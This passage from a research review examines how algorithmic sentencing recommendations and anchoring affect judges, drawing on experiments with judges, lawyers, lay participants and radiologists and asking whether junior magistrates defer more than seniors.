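The less accurate a judge is compared with the tool, the more weight the judge should give it. Suppose the tool's typical error is two months, a junior magistrate's is four and a senior judge's is two. Using the squares of these errors, the junior should give the tool a weight of 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and the senior should give it 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

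| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error alone | 4 months | 2 months |
| Best weight on the tool | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Typical error at that weight | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
| Average excess if the tool misses a fact worth 5 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |

In ordinary cases the junior gains more from the tool than the senior does, cutting their typical error by more than half. The weight w given to the tool's recommendation is the same quantity as the "weight of advice" measured in experiments. If an experiment shows juniors moving further than seniors towards good advice, that is not yet evidence of bias, because the juniors may know the limits of their own judgment.

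The last row of the table shows what happens when the junior and the senior keep their usual weights in a case the tool gets wrong. Suppose the tool recommends 10 months, but the correct sentence is five months because of a mitigating fact that nobody can enter into the tool. The junior and the senior have both heard the fact and would each give five months unaided. The junior imposes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 months, which is four too many. The senior imposes 7.5 months, which is 2.5 too many.

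The junior's mistake is applying the 0.8 weight before correcting the recommendation for a fact they know and it leaves out. They should make that correction first, then combine the result with their own estimate. If they take five months off the recommended 10, both estimates are five months and the weight no longer matters. In practice the right correction may be smaller, because the recommendation may already partly reflect the mitigation. If one in five past offenders had the same mitigation and received five months instead of 10, the average past sentence would be nine months. If the tool recommended nine, the magistrate should take off four months instead of five.

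Judged only by the size of the error, following the tool without correcting for the missing fact looks only slightly worse than ignoring it. If the junior gives the tool a weight of 0.8, their typical error in these cases is about 4.4 months, compared with four if they ignore it. But the junior's unaided sentences would be too long for some defendants and too short for others. Following the tool would mostly make sentences too long, and the defendants affected would be those with the strongest mitigation.

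The formula also breaks down if the two errors are correlated, as they could be if a magistrate learned what is normal from the same courts whose sentences trained the tool. With a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_T) / (σ_J² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Jσ_T).

If ρ is 0.5, the junior's best weight on the tool rises from 0.8 to 1, because their own estimate adds no information. The senior's stays at 0.5, but combining the estimates leaves a typical error of 1.7 months instead of 1.4. Agreement between judge and tool also becomes less reassuring, since both may have made the same mistake. If both are too harsh on average, no weight between 0 and 1 will correct that bias.

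The illustration shows only that juniors could rationally follow a sentencing tool more than seniors do and still be more exposed when the tool misses something. No magistrate could calculate the weights in it, because nobody can measure how far a sentence is from the correct one.

### What the judge notices

All of this assumes that the magistrate has noticed the mitigating fact, since a judge cannot use discretion over something they never noticed. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam argue that debates about AI in court concentrate on discretion and largely overlook perception, by which they mean a judge's capacity to register and value the important facts of a case.

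Suppose a magistrate looks at the recommendation before hearing the defence. The screen lists drug weight, age and previous convictions, so the magistrate focuses on these. When the defence lawyer says the defendant was carrying the drug under threat, the magistrate is already deciding between nine and 10 months and gives the threat little attention. Their own estimate is now 10 months instead of five, so the sentence is five months too long. The weight of advice is undefined because the estimate matches the tool's recommendation, and the magistrate could truthfully say they had used their own judgment.

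This challenges the Chief Justice's reassurance that magistrates are "not bound" better than any argument about obedience does, because the magistrate in the example never feels bound. It also means the order of events matters. Kakayun heard both sides before she opened the program in Moinol's case, so she had a chance to form a view of him first. Putting the recommendation at the top of the case file would remove that chance.

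Van Domselaar and Banks work from three hypothetical cases, each with a different tool, so they identify a risk but don't measure how often it occurs. They consider how AI could help judges see more, but conclude that it is more likely to distract them from the particulars of a case or entrench their existing biases. They also expect judges' perceptive skills to decline over time. That would be a particular problem for magistrates who had used a tool since their first week, because they might never develop those skills.

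One objection is that unaided judges also miss things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish recorded facts, which both judge and tool can use, from unrecorded facts that only the judge sees, such as remorse, and from noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. Directing judges' attention to the recorded facts could make them overlook remorse, but it could also reduce the noise. They also cite a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. If magistrates already sentence this way, a tool with six inputs might lead them to consider more factors. A form that asked why the defendant committed the offence could even remind them to ask when they would otherwise forget.

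That defence works better for facts that designers can anticipate. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) is about how law comes to recognise things it previously overlooked. A tool built on sentences from 2014 to 2019 reflects what courts paid attention to in those years. If judges then gave no weight to a defendant's history of abuse, for example, the tool has no sentences reduced for that reason to learn from. A magistrate who sees that the history matters will have to depart from the recommendation.

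## Experiments with judges and legal trainees given a number before sentencing

A recommended sentence could influence even a magistrate who notices every relevant fact and distrusts the software, because the magistrate sees a number before choosing one. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People's numerical judgments shift towards a number they have already seen, even when that number is irrelevant. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that showed either 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates than people who saw 10.

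If sentencing works the same way, telling magistrates they are "not bound" by a recommendation won't remove its influence. The German psychologist Birte Englich and her colleagues tested this on judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers.

### Random demands and dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports experiments in which legal professionals sentenced a fictitious woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. One group consisted of 39 practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read the case file and the relevant parts of the penal code, and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them that the demand was a random number and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose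 a sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences than those who saw three.

Some of them might have doubted that the number was really random. So in another experiment, 52 junior lawyers with some courtroom experience produced the demand by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. The junior lawyers with the higher number still gave longer sentences, although 79% said afterwards that the number was irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggests that the other 21% may have realised the dice had influenced them, because the question came after they had passed sentence.

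Dice are useful in these experiments because a roll carries no information about the right sentence, so any movement towards it is a mistake. Movement towards a sound recommendation is harder to interpret, because a junior magistrate may be correcting a poor first estimate.

### Demands from prosecutors

In court, judges hear prosecutors demand particular sentences. Englich and Mussweiler (2001) gave judges a case of alleged rape with either a high or a low demand. According to InThinking, a publisher of teaching materials, one of their experiments used 19 trial judges with an average age of 29 and about nine months' experience. These judges, who were similar to the young magistrates Ismail was worried about, gave longer sentences when the demand was high.

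The demand affected judges' sentences even when a computer science student, rather than a lawyer, played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004) report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months.

We can calculate a weight of advice from this result, even though nobody asked the judges for a first estimate. To do so, we assume that each judge gave the demand a weight of w and their own estimate the remaining weight, as in the earlier illustration.

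If the two groups would have given the same average sentence without a demand, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels out their own estimates and leaves w × (34 − 12) = 8, so w is about 0.36. At that weight, a magistrate who would have given six months and sees a recommendation of 10 imposes about 7.4 months, which the court file would record as an override.

Anchoring would also make sentences more consistent, as officials in Sabah and Sarawak hoped the tool would. If every magistrate sees the same number for similar cases and gives it a weight of 0.36, the spread of their sentences shrinks by 36%, whether or not the number is sound.

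### Defence lawyers are anchored too

A defence lawyer could in principle counteract a high number by arguing for a low one. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this in 2005 by asking legally trained participants to take the defence's side in the rape case. Participants recommended longer sentences for their own client when the prosecutor demanded 34 months than when the prosecutor demanded 12. None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor, and several said their strategy was to ask for the lowest possible sentence.

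The researchers then showed each of these defence recommendations, along with the prosecutor's earlier demand, to a judge or prosecutor playing the judge. Higher demands again led to higher sentences, mostly because they had raised the defence's recommendation. This bears on the second half of Ismail's warning, because a lawyer who has seen a recommendation of 10 months may ask for eight instead of five and sincerely believe this is a tough defence. One reform proposed in Malaysia would let lawyers see the recommended sentence before the hearing, which would give them time to prepare arguments against it but would also expose them to the number earlier.

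Strong defence arguments may not offset the influence of a prosecutor's number. Englich describes a shoplifting experiment in which the defence presented either its three strongest or its three weakest arguments, as rated by experienced judges. The prosecutor's number affected participants' sentences, but the quality of the arguments did not, even though participants could tell which were strong.

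Naming a lower figure might work better, and Englich thought the defence should name it first. In one of her experiments, the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect when the defence made its demand first. But *Combined Anchoring*, an experiment with 475 German law students, found that both sides' demands influenced the sentence and that their order made no difference. This is the better evidence on order because the experiment was preregistered and had a much larger sample than most of Englich's. It also suggests that showing the magistrate the tool's number last, as happened in Moinol's case, would not prevent anchoring.

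### Prosecutors as the baseline

A magistrate without a sentencing tool still hears numbers from other people. Englich cites two analyses of real court files in which judges gave great weight to prosecutors' requests, and a 2003 study by Mandeep Dhami in which bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions. The judges in Ebbesen and Konecni's 1975 bail study, described earlier, seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor.

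Court files alone can't prove that a prosecutor's request caused the judge's decision, because prosecutors ask for more in worse cases, which judges would punish more severely anyway. The experiments avoid this problem by changing the request while keeping the case the same. Together, the court files and experiments are strong evidence that prosecutors' requests influence judges.

A magistrate who uses the tool should therefore be compared with one who has heard only the prosecutor's request, rather than with one who has heard no number at all. That comparison can favour the tool. Suppose a magistrate would give six months without hearing a number, but the prosecutor asks for 14. With a weight of 0.36, the sentence becomes 8.9 months. Now suppose the tool recommends eight months, and the magistrate is drawn, with the same weight, towards the average of the two numbers, 11. The sentence falls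 to 7.8 months. The tool has anchored the magistrate, but it has also brought the sentence closer to what they would have chosen alone. A recommendation above 14 months would have made the sentence longer.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies in which a total of 8,549 participants set prison terms or sums of money such as damages. It measured the anchoring effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

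| Comparison | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| High number against low number | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Any number against no number | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73) | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.52) |

If the standard deviation of sentences for an offence were three months, an effect of 0.40 would be 1.2 months. The correction allows for small or null results that researchers never published. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections perform poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it seems to here. One paper on experienced international arbitrators contributed effects of 0.03 and 1.75. So a court could not use the pooled figure to predict how much a particular tool would change its magistrates' sentences.

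In comparisons of high and low numbers, irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.72 and numbers from a party to the case had an effect of 1.08, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gloeckner and Englich (2015) tested relevance directly and found that it mattered for some numbers but not for the low ones in their second study. A sentencing tool's number is plainly relevant, so the dice experiments probably don't exaggerate its influence. But if a number keeps much of its influence even when it is meaningless, distrusting the tool would only partly protect a magistrate.

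Research outside law is mixed on how robust anchoring is. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, and noted that later studies had found weaker and less consistent effects than the early ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much broader meta-analysis, found a large effect that remained large after correction for publication bias. It found reduced or no effects for numbers that people merely happen to see, unlike a recommendation that a magistrate has to consider.

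The sentencing experiments mostly used written cases, and the decisions had no real consequences. Longer case files do not seem to reduce the effect. When high numbers were compared with low ones, the effect was almost the same for case descriptions under 1,000 words, longer descriptions, and audio or video recordings. The lack of real consequences is harder to dismiss. Bieneck (2006), in *Soziale Informationsverarbeitung in der juristischen Urteilsfindung*, a thesis on anchoring in legal judgments, found that motivating participants to be accurate reduced the effect, whereas Englich cites earlier research outside law in which motivation made no difference. A conscientious magistrate in a real case might therefore resist a number better than a volunteer at a training conference.

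None of Englich's experiments used software, and a magistrate may treat a number from an algorithm differently. The participants also saw a number for just one case, while a Sabah magistrate may use the tool every week and learn its usual range.

### Does experience protect judges?

Anchoring depends partly on uncertainty, and junior judges have a lot of it. In Poland, 232 candidates for judicial posts wrote a sentencing judgment from the same court file, in an exam that affected their careers. The University of Cambridge reports that their fines varied by orders of magnitude and their prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. But experienced judges also disagreed about Englich's shoplifting case, with decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months, so a number could influence them too.

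The effects in four of the German experiments, as Bystranowski and colleagues calculated them, might seem to suggest that juniors are more susceptible:

| Participants | Number they saw | How many took part | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judges with about nine months' experience | Prosecutor's demand | 19 | 1.58 |
| Judges and prosecutors averaging 13 years' experience | Random demand | 39 | 0.71 |
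| Junior lawyers | Dice roll | 52 | 0.80 |
| Judges and prosecutors, some new to criminal cases | Prosecutor's and defence's demands | 42 | 1.06 |

The new trial judges showed the largest effect, but there were only 19 of them, and they saw a prosecutor's demand rather than a random number. When both numbers were random, the junior lawyers and the experienced professionals were about equally affected.

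The last experiment in the table directly compared people with and without experience of criminal cases, and Englich reports that the number influenced both groups in much the same way. But the experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference between the groups in either direction. If half of the 42 participants were experienced, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.3, which is larger than the whole effect of the number.

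The meta-analysis has more participants, but it compares people with and without legal training, not junior and senior judges. Its "legal professionals" also included judicial trainees and 244 law students. This group was slightly less anchored than lay people, at 0.84 compared with 0.94 for high against low numbers and 0.49 compared with 0.64 for a number against none, but neither difference was statistically significant.

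Englich suggests why experience might not help. When people consider whether a number could be right, they recall facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind first when they decide. In a version of the dice experiment, participants who had rolled the high number classified incriminating words faster than those who had rolled the low one. An experienced judge remembers more cases, so they can find more reasons for whatever number is on the screen. Bystranowski and colleagues are less sure of this theory because it predicts a stronger effect when people must first compare their answer with the number, and they found no reliable sign of a stronger effect.

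So the anchoring experiments support Ismail's view that a recommendation can shape a sentence, but they give little reason to worry only about young magistrates. If juniors do follow a tool more than their seniors do, the cause is more likely to be something other than anchoring, such as respect for the tool's authority or doubt about their own knowledge. Senior judges may even be harder to warn. In Englich's experiment, specialists in criminal law were more confident in their sentences than the other participants, but participants' confidence was unrelated to how much the number affected their sentences.

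## Experiments with algorithmic advice about defendants

The German experiments show that a number can influence a sentence, but the number never came from software. Other researchers have shown people a computer's assessment of a defendant and measured how much it changed their answers. Most participants were members of the public who signed up online, and in the best-known studies they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court, rather than choose a punishment.

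Researchers know what the defendants went on to do, so they can identify the cases where the computer's advice was wrong. They can detect over-reliance only in those cases.

### How far people move towards a prediction

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) analysed the answers of 103 people in the United States, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of the same 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw the prediction of a program about as accurate as COMPAS, were told it was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer. The study compared each person's answers before and after they saw the prediction, without a separate control group.

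Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, but 72% of their predictions already agreed with the program's, so they had no reason to change those. When they disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, they abandoned an answer that had matched the program's.

The advice raised accuracy only slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%. Because there were only two possible answers, every changed prediction either corrected a mistake or introduced one. A gain of 1.4 percentage points over 5,150 predictions means corrections outnumbered new mistakes by about 72, so roughly 230 of the 390 changes were corrections and 160 were new mistakes. At most 50 of those mistakes came from moving away from the advice. In the other 110 or more, people changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice, which is over-reliance even on the strictest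 definition.

People seemed more willing to accept lenient advice. They switched to predicting no further crime in 8.45% of the cases where the program advised that, and to predicting further crime in 5.7% of the cases where it advised that. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once Grgić-Hlača and colleagues controlled for differences between the defendants. If magistrates did behave this way, they would be less likely to follow the harsh recommendations that worried Ismail than lenient ones.

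In follow-up studies, telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them follow the program more, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to follow the advice did, which fits the earlier argument that people can follow a tool without trusting it. Each version had only 20 participants, so the studies could have missed moderate effects.

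Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much larger influence. Their 554 American participants estimated the percentage chance that a defendant would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. A control group of 250 saw only a description of the defendant, while the other 304 also saw an algorithm's risk estimate. Each participant assessed 25 defendants and earned more money for more accurate estimates.

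Green and Chen calculated the weight of advice using the control group's average estimate for the same defendant, instead of asking participants for a first estimate. This weight, which they call the risk score's influence, was 0.61, so people gave the algorithm more weight than their own judgment. The weight implied by the German experiment with prosecutors' demands was about 0.36.

The two American results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose somebody thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending, and the algorithm puts it at 60%. With a weight of 0.61, their estimate rises to about 48%, but they still answer no to a yes-or-no question, so the change doesn't show up in their answer. Months in prison are more like the percentage scale, so a recommendation could lengthen many sentences even if it seldom changed a magistrate's choice between prison and a fine. Participants in the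 first study had also committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, unlike those in the second.

Giving the advice a weight of 0.61 was not excessive for this task. Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. Always answering 50% would score 0.75.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
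|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the algorithm | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People without the algorithm hardly did better than if they had answered 50% every time. Those who saw its advice did better, but would have done better still by copying it, so deference is not always a fault. This result doesn't show that magistrates should copy a sentencing tool, because a magistrate hears the whole case, while the participants knew little about the defendants that the algorithm did not.

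Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the algorithm. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and people who were more confident in their own estimates did worse. But they could generally tell how much the algorithm had influenced them. The junior lawyers who rolled dice seem to have had less insight into what influenced them, since most said the number they rolled was irrelevant.

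### Uneven effects by race and wealth

Green and Chen found that the algorithm's influence depended partly on the defendant's race. It had about the same influence for Black and white defendants when its estimate was lower than the control group's, but when its estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The practical difference was small, with the algorithm raising the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. That difference was statistically significant when Green and Chen treated each estimate separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant.

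People also went above the algorithm's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). They seem to have been reacting to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the algorithm had already counted. A magistrate could make the same mistake by adding two months for a previous conviction to a recommendation that already reflects it, and the resulting sentence would look like an independent override.

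In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 professional judges a written case. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

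A court that looked only at its overall imprisonment rate could miss these two changes because they would partly cancel out. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) lists the study among those that seem to be evidence against automation bias. That is fair if automation bias means simply obeying the tool, but the risk assessment did change judges' decisions, and it helped one kind of defendant at the expense of another.

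The experiment can't show over-reliance, since nobody knows the correct sentence for the fictitious defendant. The judges saw a risk assessment, not a recommended sentence, and had to decide what it implied. This left room for their views about poor defendants to affect their decisions. A tool that recommends a specific sentence, such as nine months, leaves less room for this, although the magistrate still decides when to depart from the recommendation.

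Risk scores might also change what people think a decision is about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that more accurate predictions need not improve decisions if the scores lead people to neglect goals other than reducing risk. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS conference abstract about their experiments on pretrial release and lending, reports that people who saw the scores became more risk-averse. This suggests that accepting a risk score would change how some people sentence, although in theory a judge can accept one and sentence exactly as before.

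### Planted errors

Agudo and colleagues controlled when the advice was wrong. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases, involving homicide, threats and trespassing. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

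Half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first and had to confirm or change it. They then gave their own judgment with the assessment no longer on the screen. The other half did this in reverse, judging the case themselves before they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. Both groups could answer high, medium or low. The results for the third case, where the AI was wrong, were:

| | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
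|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 37% | 66% |
| Gave the correct answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 34% | 43% |
| Answered "medium" at that step | 46% | 43% |
| Agreed with the AI at that step | 20% | 14% |

An agreement rate would understate the AI's influence. Only 25 of the 150 people agreed with its wrong assessment, but another 67 answered "medium" even though every witness pointed the same way. Those 67 gave neither the AI's answer nor the correct one, like a magistrate who thinks six months is right, sees a recommendation of 10 and imposes eight.

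Judging the case first helped people form a correct view, but many didn't keep it after seeing the AI's assessment. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the assessment and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct answer. Kakayun heard both sides before she opened the Sabah tool. This evidence suggests that doing so probably improved her chance of forming a sound view but didn't guarantee that she would keep it.

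The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Agudo and colleagues left out the more ambiguous witness statements to see whether wrong advice would mislead people even when the answer was obvious. This time, participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among those who judged first and 28 among those who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for those who had seen the assessment.

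These shifts are modest. If people read the AI's "high" as 100 and its "low" as 0, the weight of advice was only about 0.12. But the evidence in these cases was much clearer than the evidence about the right sentence for a trace of methamphetamine, so a magistrate who is less sure of the answer might move further.

When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first improved people's judgments in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second. In the second experiment, judging the cases before seeing the AI's assessment also did little to help people correct its errors. When they confirmed or changed the assessment, only 31% of those who had judged first gave the correct answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. By contrast, according to Agudo and colleagues, participants in Green and Chen's *The Principles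 and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

### Recovering over-reliance from an agreement rate

The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, which labelled agreement as automation bias, contains better evidence of over-reliance than that label suggests. The 48 American participants read profiles based on real defendants and decided whether to grant parole. They made eight decisions alone and 16 with an AI recommendation. By design, the recommendation was right half the time, where "right" meant granting parole to people who did not reoffend and denying it to those who did. (Participants made a further 32 decisions with a chart describing bias in the AI, which did not significantly change how often they agreed with it.)

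They agreed with the plain recommendations 58.85% of the time. On its own, this figure doesn't tell us how often they followed bad advice. But their accuracy was 59.38%, and the two figures together do. Let r be the percentage of right recommendations they followed, and w the percentage of wrong ones. As half of the recommendations were right,

agreement = (r + w) / 2 = 58.85

accuracy = (r + 100 − w) / 2 = 59.38.

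Solving these equations gives r = 68.2 and w = 49.5. Without AI, participants were right 60.2% of the time, so they would have matched about 60% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones by chance.

| | Would match without AI | Matched with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 60.2% | 68.2% | +8.0 points |
| Wrong recommendations | 39.8% | 49.5% | +9.7 points |

The bad recommendations seem to have moved people about as much as the good ones. This pattern would make deference dangerous in court, but it does not show in the overall accuracy figure because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the decisions with and without AI were equally difficult, and because eight unaided decisions by each of 48 people give an imprecise baseline. Some participants may also have denied parole for reasons other than the risk of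 reoffending, and the researchers would have counted those decisions as mistakes when the person did not reoffend.

### Do people treat AI like a judge?

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments in which people received advice from both a judge and an AI. In Japan, members of the public can sit with professional judges and help decide both verdict and sentence. Participants imagined themselves in that role and indicated which sentence a killer should receive, on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

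The instructions described the judge as very experienced and the AI as having learned from a great deal of case law. Both had the same information about mitigating circumstances. One always recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence, and the researchers varied which one recommended prison. If people trusted the judge more, they should have given harsher sentences when the judge recommended prison. Watamura and colleagues expected this pattern in cases with mitigating circumstances, where people might doubt that AI could understand the defendant.

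The defendant in the first experiment was a woman who had killed her husband. In the version with mitigating circumstances, he had regularly abused her, and in the other, she was fed up with his chronic illness. The defendant in the second experiment was a man who had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to leave the house.

| | Completed the experiment | Included in the analysis | Average with mitigation | Average without mitigation |
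|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1,735 | 787 | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Second experiment | 1,731 | 860 | 3.64 | 5.98 |

The mitigating circumstances made a large difference in both experiments. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference, with or without mitigation.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI. Equal deference would fit Ismail's description of the AI as a senior judge, but the experiments can't establish it. The judge and the AI always disagreed, and nobody sentenced the defendant without advice. If both had strongly influenced people in opposite directions, the averages would have looked the same as if everyone had ignored both. A group that saw only the AI's recommendation would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

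The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that people gave the two exactly equal weight. Each experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (roughly 0.4 points on the eight-point scale), so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The main analysis excluded more than half of the online volunteers because they answered at least one question about the case incorrectly. This probably improved the quality of the answers.

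Watamura and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, in which people acting as jurors saw sentencing requests from human experts or from AI in a case of robbery and killing. They deferred to both, but more to the experts when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions. Like the Dutch studies of teachers' contracts, this experiment gives no sign that people prefer a computer's advice to a person's. But a young magistrate could defer to a computer without preferring it to a person, because its recommendation may be the only advice available.

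### From online participants to young magistrates

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) cautions that online participants in studies of this kind are not representative of experts, and that they make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. The parole and Japanese experiments only partly avoid the second problem. Participants chose what should happen to the defendant, but their choices did not send anyone to prison.

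Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend their use of lay people by arguing that real judges differ in their experience with such tools, the cases they hear and local attitudes to crime. This isn't very convincing, because randomly assigning enough judges to different groups should balance out those differences. The better argument for lay participants is that researchers can recruit hundreds of them in a few days, which makes it practical to plant errors and vary the order of the advice.

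We can't tell from these experiments whether magistrates would defer more or less than the online participants did. Magistrates know the law, and may take more care because a real person will serve the sentence. But unlike the participants, they have other cases waiting, and a senior judge may have told them that the software will make their decisions more consistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that experiments simplify the information a real judge faces. A magistrate may have more reasons to reject a recommendation, but may also find it harder to notice that it is wrong.

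None of these experiments gave junior judges a recommended sentence from software, so none tests Ismail's warning directly. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave judges a risk assessment, the new trial judges in Germany saw a sentence proposed by a prosecutor, and the Japanese participants, who saw an AI's view of the sentence, were members of the public. The computer advice was also brief, usually a score, a prediction or a one-line recommendation. A language model's draft judgment with several pages of plausible reasons might have a different effect.

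Researchers could quite easily adapt Agudo and colleagues' design for trainee magistrates. Trainees and experienced magistrates could sentence the same nine drug cases from real files, with distorted recommendations in three of them. A control group of each could work without recommendations.

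## Studies comparing novices with experienced professionals

Ismail's warning is specifically about young magistrates, so testing it requires comparing beginners with experienced people who see the same advice. Researchers have made that comparison mostly in medicine.

Novices might defer more because they can't yet reliably estimate a sentence themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 research in which people were more likely to follow automation when they trusted it more than their own judgment. A magistrate in their first month has little reason to trust their own judgment about the usual sentence. But experienced people might defer just as much, because routine makes them check less. A judge who has seen 500 sensible recommendations may stop looking up past cases that a nervous beginner would still look up.

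*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research that mostly favours the first prediction. Novices tended to follow even poor advice, and experts tended to discount even good advice. Experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. The anchoring experiments, by contrast, gave little sign that experience makes judges less susceptible to anchoring.

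### Radiologists given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made the clearest comparison in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each scan. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

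| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Wrong suggestions badly affected every group. Inexperienced radiologists misclassified four out of five scans with wrong suggestions, and even the very experienced ones misclassified more than half. The inexperienced group was also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow suggestions that made a scan look more suspicious than it was. The equivalent in court would be following a recommendation that is too harsh, which is what Ismail feared.

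When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A court that tested a sentencing tool on ordinary cases could therefore conclude that juniors use it as well as seniors do, even if the tool made rare errors. If the radiologists responded the same way to a tool that was wrong once in 20 cases, the inexperienced group would be right 76.7% of the time and the very experienced group 80.5%.

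The radiologists might respond differently to a real tool, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that Dratsch and colleagues measured reactions to a simulated product, so their figures don't apply directly to practice. The simulated tool's high error rate could have made the radiologists more careful than they would be at work. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues' results are also at least three years old, and radiologists have since had more chances to see medical AI succeed and fail.

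These figures also don't show how the radiologists would have classified the same 12 scans without any suggestion. If the experienced ones would have done better anyway, part of the gap reflects skill rather than deference.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included that missing comparison and used a commercial AI product instead of a simulated one. Nine radiologists in Munich checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. They read each scan once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

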